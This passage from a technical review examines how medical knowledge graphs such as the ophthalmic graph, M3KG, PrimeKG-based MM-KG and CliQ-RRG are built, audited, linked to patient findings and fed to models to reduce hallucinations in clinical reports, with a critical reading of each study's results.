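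The finished graph has 47,832 entities and 156,294 triples. Its 23 relation types fall into four groups: hierarchical ("is a"), causal, spatial ("located in") and clinical ("treated by", "contraindicated for"). The graph records each source's date and provenance. When two statements conflict, the most recent applicable guideline takes priority, and a senior expert decides cases this rule cannot settle. In the audit, the rule settled 94.0% of conflicts. Its decisions are easy to trace, but it ranks guidelines by date rather than strength of evidence.

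For the audit, reviewers checked 3,000 triples, sampled in proportion to the four groups. They judged 92.7% supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.7–93.6%. Support was lowest for causal triples (91.1%) and highest for hierarchical ones (94.3%). Provenance was present for 98.4% of the triples checked. If the sample is representative, about 11,400 triples in the whole graph lack support. The audit covered about 2% of the graph, so it did not identify most of them.

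Wu and colleagues also hid parts of the graph and measured the hallucination rate on 3,512 retinal photographs. This rate is the percentage of responses with at least one hallucinated claim. The table also shows the share of critical evidence the system retrieved and the hallucination rate from a separate ablation that removed the graph.

| Graph available to the system | Critical evidence retrieved | Hallucination rate |
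|---|---|---|
| All critical relations | 87.6% | 22.2% |
| 90% of critical relations | 85.9% | 22.8% |
| 75% of critical relations | 81.4% | 24.6% |
| 50% of critical relations | 71.0% | 28.9% |
| Edges of rare or new entities hidden | 63.7% | 32.1% |
| No graph | – | 29.8% |

Wu and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if it has neither a sufficient match in the image nor a supporting path in the graph. If they scored claims against the reduced graph, hiding edges would raise the hallucination rate even if the model wrote the same words. It is unclear whether they did, which weakens the evidence that a more complete graph prevents more hallucinations. Hiding the edges of rare and new entities also produced a higher rate than removing the whole graph, which is odd. Either a graph with those gaps is worse than none, or the two experiments scored claims differently.

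The definition also misses some unsupported claims. If the model reports haemorrhages in a healthy retina, the image does not support the claim. But the graph may well contain a path from haemorrhages to diabetic retinopathy, and then the claim would not count as a hallucination, because medical knowledge would have been used in place of evidence from the patient.

### M3KG, a graph of what radiologists write

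In *R2GenKG*, Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built M3KG from chest X-ray reports instead of guidelines, to help a vision-language model write new reports. They first used GPT-4o to label the entities and relations in a subset of existing reports. They then used these labels to train two smaller models, which extracted triples from the reports of CheXpert Plus, a public collection. The graph has 2,477 entities and 37,424 triples, along with 6,943 pieces of visual data from image regions associated with particular diseases.

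The graph has the same three relations as RadGraph: "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of". Most entities are body parts, disorders, devices, procedures or sizes. Each entity has a UMLS identifier, and most of its description also comes from UMLS. The entry for "lung", for example, includes a standard definition and alternative names.

M3KG's UMLS identifiers make it look more authoritative than it is. UMLS defines "opacity" and "pneumonia", but the edge between them comes from radiologists writing that an opacity was suggestive of pneumonia. They may have been right about those patients, or they may have been cautious, mistaken or following a local habit, so the edge does not show that the relation is medically established. An audit would have to check whether the reports contain each relation and, separately, whether medical evidence supports it.

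Some relations occur tens of thousands of times in the reports and others only once or twice, so Wang, Qiao and colleagues keep only the frequent ones when they prepare the graph for the model. This removes some extraction errors, but it also removes true facts about rare diseases and keeps relations that only reflect common habits of phrasing. Most earlier graphs made from reports were much smaller (three had 27, 137 and 200 entities) and often connected two findings simply because they appeared in the same reports.

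### Which graphs are curated

A curated graph needs vetted sources and at least some human checking of its facts. UMLS and RadLex meet these requirements as vocabularies. PrimeKG meets them mainly through the databases it merges, but a merged graph can still contain facts that people didn't write. OptimusKG, for example, draws on a database of side effects that a language model extracted from drug labels.

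The ophthalmic graph also qualifies, though nobody has checked most of its triples individually. The graph that Hu and colleagues used to answer questions is a mixture. Experts reviewed the 15,636 triples from older guidelines, but the other 19,036, from the 2024 edition, have only automatic scores. M3KG does not qualify because it was built from statements about individual patients, and a language model supplied the labels used to train its extractors.

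### How errors add up along a path

Systems often combine several triples. HalluciGuard-Eye follows edges up to two steps from the first triples it retrieves, and its check of treatment recommendations accepts paths of up to three edges between a diagnosis and a treatment. A path is sound only if every edge on it is right. If a share *p* of edges is right and errors are independent, a path of *k* edges is right with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For the ophthalmic graph:

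- two steps: 0.927 × 0.927 = 0.86
- three steps: 0.927 × 0.927 × 0.927 = 0.80

So one in five three-step paths contains at least one wrong edge. The same calculation for other graphs shows how quickly paths become useless as the error rate rises.

| Triples | One edge right | Two-step path right | Three-step path right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAKA | 96.6% | 93% | 90% |
| Ophthalmic graph | 92.7% | 86% | 80% |
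| GraphMERT's diabetes graph | 69.8% | 49% | 34% |
| Hu and colleagues' sample from the 2024 guideline | 54.5% | 30% | 16% |

Errors are probably not independent. One misread passage can produce several wrong triples, and a node that wrongly merges two diseases can make many of its edges wrong. When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer paths, so a path is more likely to be entirely right. If the edges of each path were either all right or all wrong, 92.7% of paths in the ophthalmic graph would be right at any length. In the worst case, where no path has more than one wrong edge, 78% of three-step paths would be right, close to the figure for independent errors.

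The larger uncertainty is whether edges on retrieved paths are as reliable as the average edge, because a wrong edge at a well-connected node can appear on thousands of paths.

A path can also mislead when every edge is right. Heart failure and pneumonia may both cause pleural effusion, so two true triples connect them, but this path does not support a claim that a patient with heart failure has pneumonia. The 80% is therefore the share of three-step paths whose facts are all right, and the share that justifies a conclusion is lower.

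### Carrying the quality of each fact through to the answer

Most builders use quality checks to decide which triples to keep and then discard the results, so a triple that barely passed looks the same as one that experts confirmed. Hu and colleagues instead store a quality score with each triple and use it again when a model answers questions. Their experiments use only text.

The score *Q* combines two parts:

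*Q* = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × evidence

The structure part measures whether the entities and the relation match the approved lists, and whether the relation can join entities of those types and runs in the right direction. The evidence part combines how many of the three models extracted the triple, how many passages it came from, and whether a person accepted it. Human review has the most weight. Triples with a *Q* of at least 0.85 form the core tier, those from 0.70 to 0.85 the extended tier, and the rest the exploratory tier.

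For each question, the system ranks triples by 0.4 × *Q* + 0.6 × relevance. The prompt then groups them by tier, with instructions to rely mainly on core triples and not to present exploratory ones as definite. Each triple also includes the identifier of its guideline passage, so a reader can trace it to the original wording and see any conditions the triple omits.

On 300 triples from the older guidelines, about 94% of the core tier and 78% of the extended tier were right. The score was less reliable for the 2024 edition, where it could not use human review as a signal. Given one right and one wrong triple, it ranked the right one higher about 75% of the time. Checking structure alone did so 65% of the time, because a false triple can still have a valid form.

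Ranking by quality as well as relevance reduced the share of questions whose answers omitted required facts from 8.3% to 5.0%. Grouping the triples by tier in the prompt then lowered the share of answers that conflicted with the guidelines or the graph from 4.7% to 2.7%, but this drop could be due to chance. The rate of unsupported claims was 28.8% for the complete system and 72.1% for a model without retrieval. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the quality scores, because the system retrieved guideline passages as well as triples.

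The test conditions favoured the full system. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions for the omission and conflict tests from existing paths in the graph, so the graph always contained the required facts. The same language model, GLM-4-Plus, helped extract the triples, wrote the answers and judged them. Two clinicians, blinded to which system produced each answer, also rated the full system higher than no retrieval, at 4.68 versus 4.21 on a five-point scale.

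### Why a missing edge does not show that a claim is false

If a graph has no edge between a disease and a finding, the two may not be linked in medicine. But the builders may also have left out the source that describes the link, the extraction program may have missed it, or the link may have been discovered after the graph was built. In the ophthalmic graph, extraction had a recall of 87.6%, so it missed about one in eight of the annotated facts in the text.

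A graph contradicts a claim only if it contains information incompatible with that claim. For example, the triple "drug A – contraindicated for – disease B" contradicts a recommendation to give drug A for disease B. If the graph only lacks an "indicated for" edge between the two, it doesn't support the recommendation, but medical knowledge outside the graph may still support it.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026), which tests claims in text-only answers to biomedical questions, shows how a checking program can inflate a model's measured hallucination rate by treating missing facts as contradictions. One source of graph facts, DRKG, has about 5.8 million edges but concentrates on drugs, genes and diseases, and it covered only 62.7% of the claims. For this reason, adding it raised the measured rate for one model, Meditron3-8B, from 14.6% to 27.3%. With BioPortal's collection of medical vocabularies, which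 covered 94.2% of the claims, the rate was 13.5%.

PrimeKG's gaps also reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so rare diseases and new treatments are more likely to be missing. *molIEreVIS*, a tool for examining predictions about new uses for existing drugs, lets an expert decide how to handle these gaps. If PrimeKG has little on how a new kind of drug works, the expert can treat this as a possible gap in current knowledge instead of rejecting the drug.

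## Linking a patient's findings to the graph and retrieving the right facts

Even a graph without a single wrong triple can lead to unsupported claims if a system retrieves facts about a finding the patient doesn't have. A system that starts from an image typically works in three steps:

1. A vision model turns the image into named findings, such as "pulmonary edema".
2. A linking program matches each finding to a node in the graph.
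3. A retrieval program fetches the relations around that node and passes them to the model that writes the text.

Suppose the vision model reports edema on a normal radiograph. The linking program picks the right node for edema, and the retrieval program returns the triple "edema – suggests – heart failure". Both programs have worked correctly and the triple is true, but a report of "edema, suggesting heart failure" contains two unsupported claims, the second of which was added by the graph.

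### Naming the findings

Vision models can make this kind of error very often. MM-KG, a system Du and colleagues built to join patient records to PrimeKG, uses BiomedCLIP to name the findings in each chest radiograph. At the default match threshold of 0.5, BiomedCLIP reported some findings at up to 21.8 times their true prevalence. For the most over-reported finding, at least 95% of the reports must have been false, because real cases could account for at most one in 21.8.

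Du and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each finding, using reference labels for 203,999 imaging studies, and dropped findings with an AUROC below 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better threshold brings the number of reported findings closer to the true number, but it doesn't make the model better at telling which patients have them.

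*CliQ-RRG* (Raghaw, Dar and colleagues, 2026) describes a report generator with a similar weakness. Its classifier predicts 13 of the 14 CheXbert labels from the radiograph. Averaged over these labels, only 54.1% of its "positive" predictions match the label from the reference report. The system then uses these predictions to help choose which part of the graph to search.

Another approach searches the graph with the image itself, without first naming the finding. *MKG-RAG-Bench* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MedMKG, a medical graph built from MIMIC data in which some of the nodes are images. When a question named the entity in words, the first ten results contained 61.6% of the relevant triples. When an image replaced the name, the best method found 15.3%. A method that captioned the image and searched with the caption found almost nothing, because the search couldn't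 recover what the caption got wrong or left out. All the methods used general-purpose encoders without further training, so encoders trained on medical images would probably do better.

The same paper also tested MedMKG with models that answer questions about images. On two public medical question sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, every form of retrieval from the graph gave lower BLEU scores than no retrieval. Wang, Hoang and colleagues suggest that the graph often lacked the fact a question needed, and that irrelevant triples then interfered with the model's answers. When they wrote new questions from the graph's own triples, so that the graph always contained the answer, retrieval raised GPT-5's exact matches from 0.9% to as much as 23.5% on text questions, but only from 2.0% to 8.1% on image questions.

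### Matching a finding to a node

A correctly named finding can still be linked to the wrong node. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on linking phrases in hospital discharge summaries to SNOMED CT codes. Without retrieval, 10.9–19.3% of the codes they produced did not exist in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT, which is how the paper defines a hallucination. The models saw only text, and all three have since been superseded.

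Retrieval almost eliminated these invented codes. A program looked up the five SNOMED CT names closest to each phrase, and the model had to choose among them. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. But an existing code can still be the wrong one, and the models were worse at finding the right codes with retrieval. Their best F1 was 22.6%, compared with 61.2% for the best model without it. KIRI, a program that can only output codes from its dictionary, reached 77.6%.

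The test probably understates the language models' accuracy. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells linking software, which supplied many of the "correct" answers. A model that chose a slightly broader concept or a different stretch of text would lose points. KIRI also had training notes annotated in the same way. Still, when the researchers marked the exact phrases to link, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the expected code only 45.3% of the time.

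For a graph system, choosing the wrong existing code is more dangerous than inventing one. A simple lookup exposes an invented code, but a wrong existing code leads the system to true facts about a different condition.

MM-KG mostly uses fixed rules for linking. For each observation, it tries these routes in order:

1. an exact match between identifiers
2. a synonym
3. a broader parent concept, with safeguards
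4. a match on the name alone, with a blocklist of names to exclude

An observation with no valid match stays unlinked. The latest version of the mapping links 4,168 diagnosis codes by exact match, 3,565 by synonym, 2,238 by parent concept and 266 by name, so about 59% of the linked codes rely on a looser method than exact matching. Links to parent concepts are less precise, because a fact about a group of diseases may not hold for every disease in it.

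Together the routes cover 80.5% of the disease diagnoses in the records, but coverage does not measure how many links are correct. Du and colleagues found 21 codes that mean different things in the ninth and tenth versions of the International Classification of Diseases. For example, E8341 means a transport accident in the ninth and hypermagnesemia (too much magnesium in the blood) in the tenth. A program that ignores the version would retrieve facts about magnesium for a patient who had been in a transport accident.

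A correct link is also useless if it doesn't lead to clinical facts. Du and colleagues built a second graph from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that includes brain scans. A better mapping raised the share of linked imaging features from 35.8% to 88.4%, but none of the linked brain regions had a path to a disease, drug or symptom. Almost all of their edges in PrimeKG described which genes are active in which tissue, and the team had excluded those edges as noise. The team then created the missing paths by connecting abnormal scan measurements to clinical signs, but no expert has yet checked these connections.

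### How MM-KG separates the patient from medical knowledge

MM-KG's main graph covers 51,844 patients from MIMIC, including their radiographs, and has two layers. The patient layer holds diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory values, and findings from both radiographs and radiologists' reports. Each observation keeps a pointer to its source record and time. The knowledge layer is PrimeKG.

Only alignment edges connect the layers, and each observation has at most one such edge. Deleting it disconnects the observation from all medical facts but changes nothing else. If BiomedCLIP and a radiologist both report edema, the graph keeps separate observations that point to the same concept, so a reader can see which observation a claim is based on.

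For a question about a patient and a drug, the retrieval program fetches the patient's observations and the drug's complete list of relations of the relevant type, such as contraindications. It fetches the same patient observations whatever the question.

One question is whether vancomycin, an antibiotic, is contraindicated for an 83-year-old woman in intensive care. She has no coded diagnoses, but her creatinine of 4.3–4.4 mg/dL indicates severe kidney impairment. PrimeKG lists six conditions in which vancomycin is contraindicated, including kidney disease. Qwen3.5-35B, a text model, assigned "yes" a probability of 0.026 with only her laboratory values, 0.002 with only the list, and 0.651 with both. She was also taking doxycycline, whose PrimeKG list of contraindications includes no kidney condition. The probability of "yes" for doxycycline was 0.025 with both her laboratory values and that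 list.

The prompt lists the laboratory values and the conditions separately, without the alignment edges, so the model has to work out that such a high creatinine means kidney disease. The mapping to PrimeKG still determines which answer counts as correct.

### Testing patient evidence and graph facts together

Du and colleagues wrote 3,200 yes-or-no questions of this kind. Each concerns a condition that appears in the laboratory values or the radiologist's report but not in the coded diagnoses. For every question whose answer is "yes", they wrote a matching question about another drug that the same patient received, for which the answer is "no".

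Early versions of the questions allowed shortcuts. Drugs with the answer "no" often had no list in PrimeKG, so a model could score well by answering "no" whenever the list was missing. The researchers then required a list for every drug and matched the lists by length. They also removed "no" questions whose list contained a near-synonym of one of the patient's findings.

The model answered each question under four conditions, all of which included the patient's age, sex, coded diagnoses and drugs. Condition A added nothing, B added the laboratory values and the findings from images and reports, C added the graph facts, and D added everything from B and C. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, so guessing scores 0.5.

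| Type of question | A: neither | B: patient evidence | C: graph facts | D: both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindication, condition in the report | 0.496 | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.751 | +0.182 |
| Contraindication, condition in laboratory values | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.560 | 0.636 | +0.068 |
| Drug acts on a protein involved in the condition | 0.524 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.616 | +0.103 |
| Finding is a listed side effect | 0.475 | 0.449 | 0.494 | 0.600 | +0.132 |
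| All 3,200 questions | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.532 | 0.651 | +0.122 |

The interaction measures how much more the patient evidence helps when the model also has the graph facts, or equally, how much more the facts help when it has the evidence:

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A) = (0.651 − 0.532) − (0.498 − 0.501) = 0.122

Patient evidence alone made almost no difference, but it raised the score by 0.119 when the facts were also provided. This fits the argument that a clinical claim needs both kinds of support, though the researchers designed the questions to show this by choosing cases where neither source alone would be enough. In the 146 contraindication questions where the coded diagnoses already revealed the condition, the facts alone gave a score of 0.783, and there was no significant interaction between the two sources.

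The accuracy in condition D is modest. With all the evidence in the prompt, the model still got about 35% of the questions wrong.

The result held in a second group of patients. On 70 questions about ADNI participants, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had an AUROC of 0.860 with both sources and between 0.55 and 0.57 in the other three conditions. The interaction was 0.299, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.065 to 0.532) because there were so few questions.

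### Removing the decisive fact

Adding graph facts also makes a prompt longer and adds medical terms, either of which might change a model's answers. To test this, Du and colleagues kept the patient evidence the same and altered the graph facts. For each of 1,244 patients, the model ranked five drugs the patient had received by how likely each was to be contraindicated or to have caused one of the patient's findings. Hits@1 is the share of patients for whom the model ranked the right drug first, so random guessing would score 0.200.

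| What the model received | Hits@1 |
|---|---|
| Patient evidence and the correct facts | 0.575 |
| The same, with the decisive edge deleted | 0.299 |
| The same, with the right drug's facts replaced by another drug's | 0.237 |
| The same, with the facts shuffled among the five drugs | 0.185 |
| Patient evidence only | 0.304 |
| Graph facts only | 0.278 |
| Neither | 0.293 |

Deleting a single relation removed the whole benefit, even though nearly all of the graph text remained. Shuffling the facts lowered the model's score to about chance, below its score with no facts. So the benefit came from the right fact about the right drug. Du and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the alignment edges, but these tests changed the retrieved facts, not the alignment edges, so they don't show how much harm a wrong link would do.

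The shuffled result also shows that a model can confidently use misplaced facts. The model had some ability to identify the right drug without the graph, but the wrong facts overrode it.

In a separate test on 114 ADNI questions, the model also had to cite the facts it used. All 85 of its citations referred to relations it had received, and it cited the decisive relation for 53 of the 57 questions whose answer was "yes". After the researchers deleted that relation, the model never made it up. For 48 of the 57 questions, it cited another relation from the list, which was real but did not provide the fact needed to answer the question. It cited nothing for the other nine.

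### Facts that a system retrieves but the model does not use

A model can answer wrongly because retrieval missed the right fact, or because it had the fact and didn't use it correctly. In a held-out set, the correct answer to 1,199 questions was "yes". MM-KG failed to supply the necessary evidence for only 4 of them, but the model answered "no" to another 442. When the researchers gave it only the relations that led to the answer, it still got 251 wrong. So by this point most of the errors came from the text model, and better retrieval could fix only some of them.

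Shorter prompts helped. MM-KG's prompts had a median of 1,206 tokens (fragments of text) and gave an AUROC of 0.731. A prompt of about 32,000 tokens that included nearly everything in the record and the graph contained almost as many of the necessary facts but gave an AUROC of 0.650.

However, cutting a list short is a bad way to save space. In a test of general drug questions, with no patient involved, balanced accuracy was 0.718 when the model was given at most 12 relations per drug and 0.913 when it was given the full list. For side effects, the shortened list was worse than no list (0.642 against 0.725). PrimeKG gives a typical drug 43 side effects, so the one in question was usually missing from the shortened list, and the model seems to have treated its absence as a "no".

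Accuracy also fell when the answer was more than one edge away. Du and colleagues tested this on PrimeKG, again with questions that involved no patient. The model answered without the graph, with a fixed set of retrieved facts, or by searching the graph itself, one query at a time.

| Steps between the two entities | No graph | Fixed set of facts | Model searches the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (three types of question) | 0.57–0.82 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.92–0.98 |
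| Two | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

When the model's own search failed, it often answered that the relation did not exist. With a fixed set of facts, it made the opposite mistake at two steps, answering "yes" to 82% of the questions when the correct answer to half of them was "no". The one-step scores well below 0.5 are strange, since guessing would do better. Du and colleagues mention that an output limit cut off answers in some earlier runs, which may partly explain these low scores.

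A language model can answer multi-step questions more easily when the retrieval program follows the path through the graph and gives it the result. In the general drug questions, a larger model with complete lists scored 0.95–0.98 on two-step relations and 0.79 on three-step ones. This is only a rough comparison because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that the retrieval program should do the searching rather than the language model.

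### Models follow wrong edges as readily as right ones

All of these tests counted an answer as correct if it agreed with PrimeKG. To see what happens when PrimeKG itself is doubtful, Du and colleagues checked its contraindications against prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. Doctors consistently avoided the drug for 649 of the listed drug-condition pairs but consistently prescribed it for 1,817. One of the 1,817 is fondaparinux for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin. PrimeKG is wrong here, because fondaparinux is a standard treatment for this reaction.

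The model relied about equally on contraindications that doctors respected and those they ignored, with interactions of 0.145 and 0.150, measured by AUROC. Prescribing habits don't prove whether a contraindication is correct, but the model showed no sign of using its own medical knowledge to discount doubtful edges. A graph with wrong contraindications would therefore lead to wrong answers, even though a reader could trace them to their source.

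### What MM-KG shows about models that read images

MM-KG is the most careful test so far of whether graph facts and patient evidence work together, but several of its features limit what it shows about reports written from images.

BiomedCLIP turned the radiographs into a list of findings, and a text model that never saw the images gave the answers. Ranking accuracy depended more on laboratory values and the radiologist's report than on BiomedCLIP's findings. Removing BiomedCLIP's findings raised Hits@1 from 0.575 to 0.590, which could be due to chance. Removing the laboratory values lowered it to 0.427, and removing the findings from the radiologist's report lowered it to 0.452.

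The correct answers also came from PrimeKG, so the system was scored against the same graph it used. An answer of "no" meant only that PrimeKG had no matching edge. For the woman on vancomycin, "yes" is correct by this standard, although doctors often give the drug at a lower dose to patients with poor kidney function. The task was largely to match the patient's conditions against the drug's list. On the 114 ADNI questions, a program that did only this had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.859 for the language model.

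Finally, every question named a drug and a type of relation, which specified exactly what to retrieve. A model writing a free report has no such question to guide retrieval. Reporting may therefore be closer to another of Du and colleagues' tasks, predicting which of 28,582 intensive care stays ended in death. For that task, the prompt contained PrimeKG's facts about the patient's drugs and conditions, without a question to narrow them down. Removing all of these facts changed the language model's AUROC of 0.733 by 0.002, less than the difference between some runs with identical prompts. A neural network trained on the graph also did no measurably better with PrimeKG than without it. These results give little reason to expect that general background facts will help with reports, although predicting death is a different task.

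### CliQ-RRG: searching outwards from a draft report

CliQ-RRG does write reports from images, and it solves the problem of what to retrieve by writing a draft first. A decoder produces the draft from the radiograph and the classifier's 13 predictions. The system then gives every entity *v* in its graph a score:

score(*v*) = *α* × similarity(draft, *v*) + (1 − *α*) × label(*v*)

Here label(*v*) is 1 if the classifier's prediction for the disease category of *v* passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The system starts from the ten highest-scoring entities, follows edges for at most two steps from each, ranks the paths, and attaches the best ones to the draft as text. A language model, Llama-3-8B, turns the result into a short summary and yes-or-no questions with answers.

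Both parts of the score depend on the vision model. If the draft mentions pneumonia that isn't there and the classifier predicts it too, pneumonia will rank near the top and the system will collect facts about it. The retrieval step doesn't check findings against the image.

In the ablation on MIMIC-CXR, adding the graph raised precision on CheXbert labels from 0.542 to 0.601, recall from 0.565 to 0.621 and F1 from 0.553 to 0.610. Since recall also rose, the system did not just make fewer claims. On average, about 40% of the positive findings still had no match in the reference report, down from about 46%.

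This is direct evidence from a system that reads images and uses a graph, but the graph is not curated. Raghaw and colleagues extracted it automatically from about 5,000 PubMed documents and report no human check of the triples. CheXbert supplied the training labels for the classifier that guides retrieval, and it also scores the result. If the scored text includes the attached paths, CheXbert could count a path that names a predicted disease as a finding. A control with facts about the wrong disease, like the shuffled facts in MM-KG, would show whether the medical content matters.

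The limit of two steps seems sensible. F1 was 0.589 with one step, 0.610 with two and 0.595 with three, and Raghaw and colleagues attribute the drop at three to irrelevant anatomical associations. The choice of starting points probably matters more, but the paper gives two different figures for F1 without them, 0.548 in a table and 0.591 in the text. If the lower figure is correct, using a graph is no better than using none when the search starts in the wrong place.

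A radiologist also compared 500 of the final question-and-answer pairs with the reference reports and judged only two (0.4%) to be hallucinated, meaning contradictory or unsupported. This is hard to reconcile with the CheXbert precision, although the two assessments covered different texts. There was no version without the graph for comparison, so the figure doesn't show what the graph contributed.

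### MKG-CARE: reaching the graph through similar cases

*MKG-CARE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses an image by finding similar ones in a graph, without naming any findings. Each image in the graph is linked to its diagnosis and to the visible signs that experts recorded for it. The graphs are small, with 60 to 163 entities, and cover breast, skin, retinal and digestive tract images. The system picks a diagnosis from a fixed list and does not write a report.

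To decide how many similar images to use, the system ranks them by similarity *S* and compares neighbours in the ranking:

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = log(*S*<sub>*i*</sub> / *S*<sub>*i*+1</sub>)

When *u*<sub>*i*</sub> exceeds a threshold, similarity has dropped sharply, and the system discards everything after image *i*. This removes matches that are clearly worse than the best ones, but it doesn't help when all the matches are equally poor, because similarity then never drops sharply.

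The system next follows one edge from each remaining image to its diagnosis and signs. It combines this information with the new image to make a first prediction. It also runs its classifier on each retrieved image. The final prediction combines the first prediction with these results, giving more weight to images that are more similar to the new one and that the classifier is more confident about. A reader can see how much each earlier case contributed.

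Xu and colleagues removed the parts one after another and measured accuracy on two collections, Kvasir (digestive tract) and RetinaMNIST (retina).

| Version | Kvasir | RetinaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.0% | 58.8% |
| Without the weighting of retrieved cases | 83.6% | 58.0% |
| Also without passing information through the graph | 82.7% | 56.3% |
| Also without some of the graph's informative nodes | 82.0% | 56.0% |
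| The image encoder alone | 79.3% | 54.3% |

The graph's content seems to matter little. Removing informative nodes lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on Kvasir and 0.3 on RetinaMNIST, which has only 1,600 images, so 0.3 points is fewer than five of them. But these nodes were removed after the system had already lost its main way of using them. A fairer test kept the rest of the system and only stopped information from flowing between nodes, so the system could use the retrieved images but not their signs and diagnoses. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.2% on Kvasir and from 83.6% to 82.5% on a collection of skin images.

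These signs and diagnoses also describe other patients. Even if an expert recorded them correctly, they are evidence about the new patient only if the two images share the features that matter for the diagnosis. Overall similarity between chest radiographs is a poor guide to whether they share those features. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, the system retrieved at least one abnormal case for 24 of 28 normal radiographs, because the image encoder responded more to anatomy and to how the image was taken than to disease.

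## Giving graph facts to the model as it writes

A system can use retrieved triples in three ways. It can write them into the prompt as sentences, convert them into vectors (lists of numbers) and mix these into the model's internal state, or use them to choose among several drafts the model has finished.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text and picking one. Facts in the prompt or the model's internal state shift these probabilities, but they don't reduce the probability of an unsupported sentence to zero. Choosing between drafts can't rule out unsupported sentences either, because the system has to keep one draft even if they all contain the same unsupported claim. Ruling them out would take a separate rule that blocks or deletes them, and none of the systems below has one.

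### Facts as sentences in the prompt

Graph facts are easiest to inspect when they are in the prompt. In CliQ-RRG, for example, Raghaw and colleagues attach graph paths to the draft report as text. A reader can then see which facts the language model received, but not which of them affected its wording.

*PathKGen* (Rajapaksha, Herath and colleagues, 2026) used this method to write reports on microscope slides of tumours. A classifier predicts the tumour type from the slide and the organ it came from. The system then looks up that type in a small graph (177 entities and 317 edges) and adds the tumour type's typical features to the prompt. GPT-4o extracted the features from pathology reports, and a program linked them to UMLS concepts. Pathologists reviewed the result, a check that few graphs in image-reading systems have had.

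Two slides with the same predicted tumour type get identical text from the graph. The graph therefore supplies only general medical knowledge about that type, and the model has to identify from each slide which of the typical features the patient's tumour has.

The table shows the reports' scores on WSI-Precision, for which a language model checks each generated report against claims from the reference report. The first four rows compare separately trained versions. In the last two, the researchers kept the full model and changed only what it looked up.

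| Information given to the model besides the slide | WSI-Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.466 |
| Predicted tumour type | 0.457 |
| Organ | 0.448 |
| Predicted type, organ and typical features | 0.480 |
| The same, looked up for the correct type | 0.483 |
| The same, looked up for a random wrong type | 0.254 |

The graph's benefit is small. The full version scored 0.014 higher than the version with no added text, while adding only the organ lowered the score by 0.018. With 208 test reports and no confidence intervals, the gain could be due to chance.

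The harm from a wrong lookup is much larger. With the same slide, the score fell by almost half. The added text probably named the wrong tumour as well as listing its features, so the features may not explain the whole drop. Wrong lookups should be rare on this test set, where the classifier was right 97.5% of the time, but a weaker classifier would cause more of them. The drop also shows that the model relied heavily on the prompt even when the slide contradicted it.

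Retrieved text can have a similar effect without a graph. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) asked vision-language models whether statements about PET/CT scans, which are used to look for cancer, matched the images. Adding similar patients' reports or passages from medical documents mostly replaced some errors with others. About half of the statements on diagnoses were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 72% of these false statements with the added text and 58% without it, but a slightly larger share of the statements it rejected were true. Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model, caught 50% with the added text and 65% without it.

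Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted more false statements when each statement came with a clinician's written argument. The share of false statements they caught fell from 88% to 70% for Pro and from 96% to 74% for Flash. Without the arguments, both models had also rejected many true statements, and the arguments made them more likely to accept true and false statements alike. Arguments written by a language model did not have this effect on either model. These models are no longer current, and the experiment didn't involve triples, but it suggests a risk for any system that adds fluent medical reasons to a prompt, because a plausible explanation for a finding can lead a model to accept it when it isn't there.

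### Facts as vectors in the model's internal state

HalluciGuard-Eye, the model that reads eye images with the help of an ophthalmic graph, uses the other two routes. Wu and colleagues call the first of these gated fusion. While the model writes, its internal state at each step is a vector *h*. A small network turns the retrieved triples into a second vector *e*, and another part of the system produces a vector *a* that summarises how the image relates to the text. The system combines them in two steps:

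*g* = σ(*W*[*h*; *a*; *e*] + *b*)

*h*′ = *g* ⊙ *h* + (1 − *g*) ⊙ MLP([*a*; *e*])

The square brackets join vectors end to end. *W* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ maps each entry of the result to a value between 0 and 1 to give the gate *g*. MLP is a small neural network, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where an entry of *g* is 0.8, the new state *h*′ takes 80% of its value from the model's own state and 20% from the mixture of image and graph.

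The gate balances the model's own state against the image and the graph together. It has no separate setting for the graph, so the balance between the image and the triples depends on what the small network learned in training. The vector *e* blends all the retrieved triples, so a reader can list what the system retrieved but can't tell from the gate which triple led to which sentence.

Safari, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-Rad*, use a simpler gate to write reports on chest CT images with PrimeKG. Their gate is a single number λ between 0 and 1:

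*Z* = λ*H* + (1 − λ)*s*

*H* represents the image, *s* is the result of following a path through the graph, and *Z* is what the text decoder receives. When λ is 1, the decoder receives only *H*, which still contains graph information mixed in at an earlier step.

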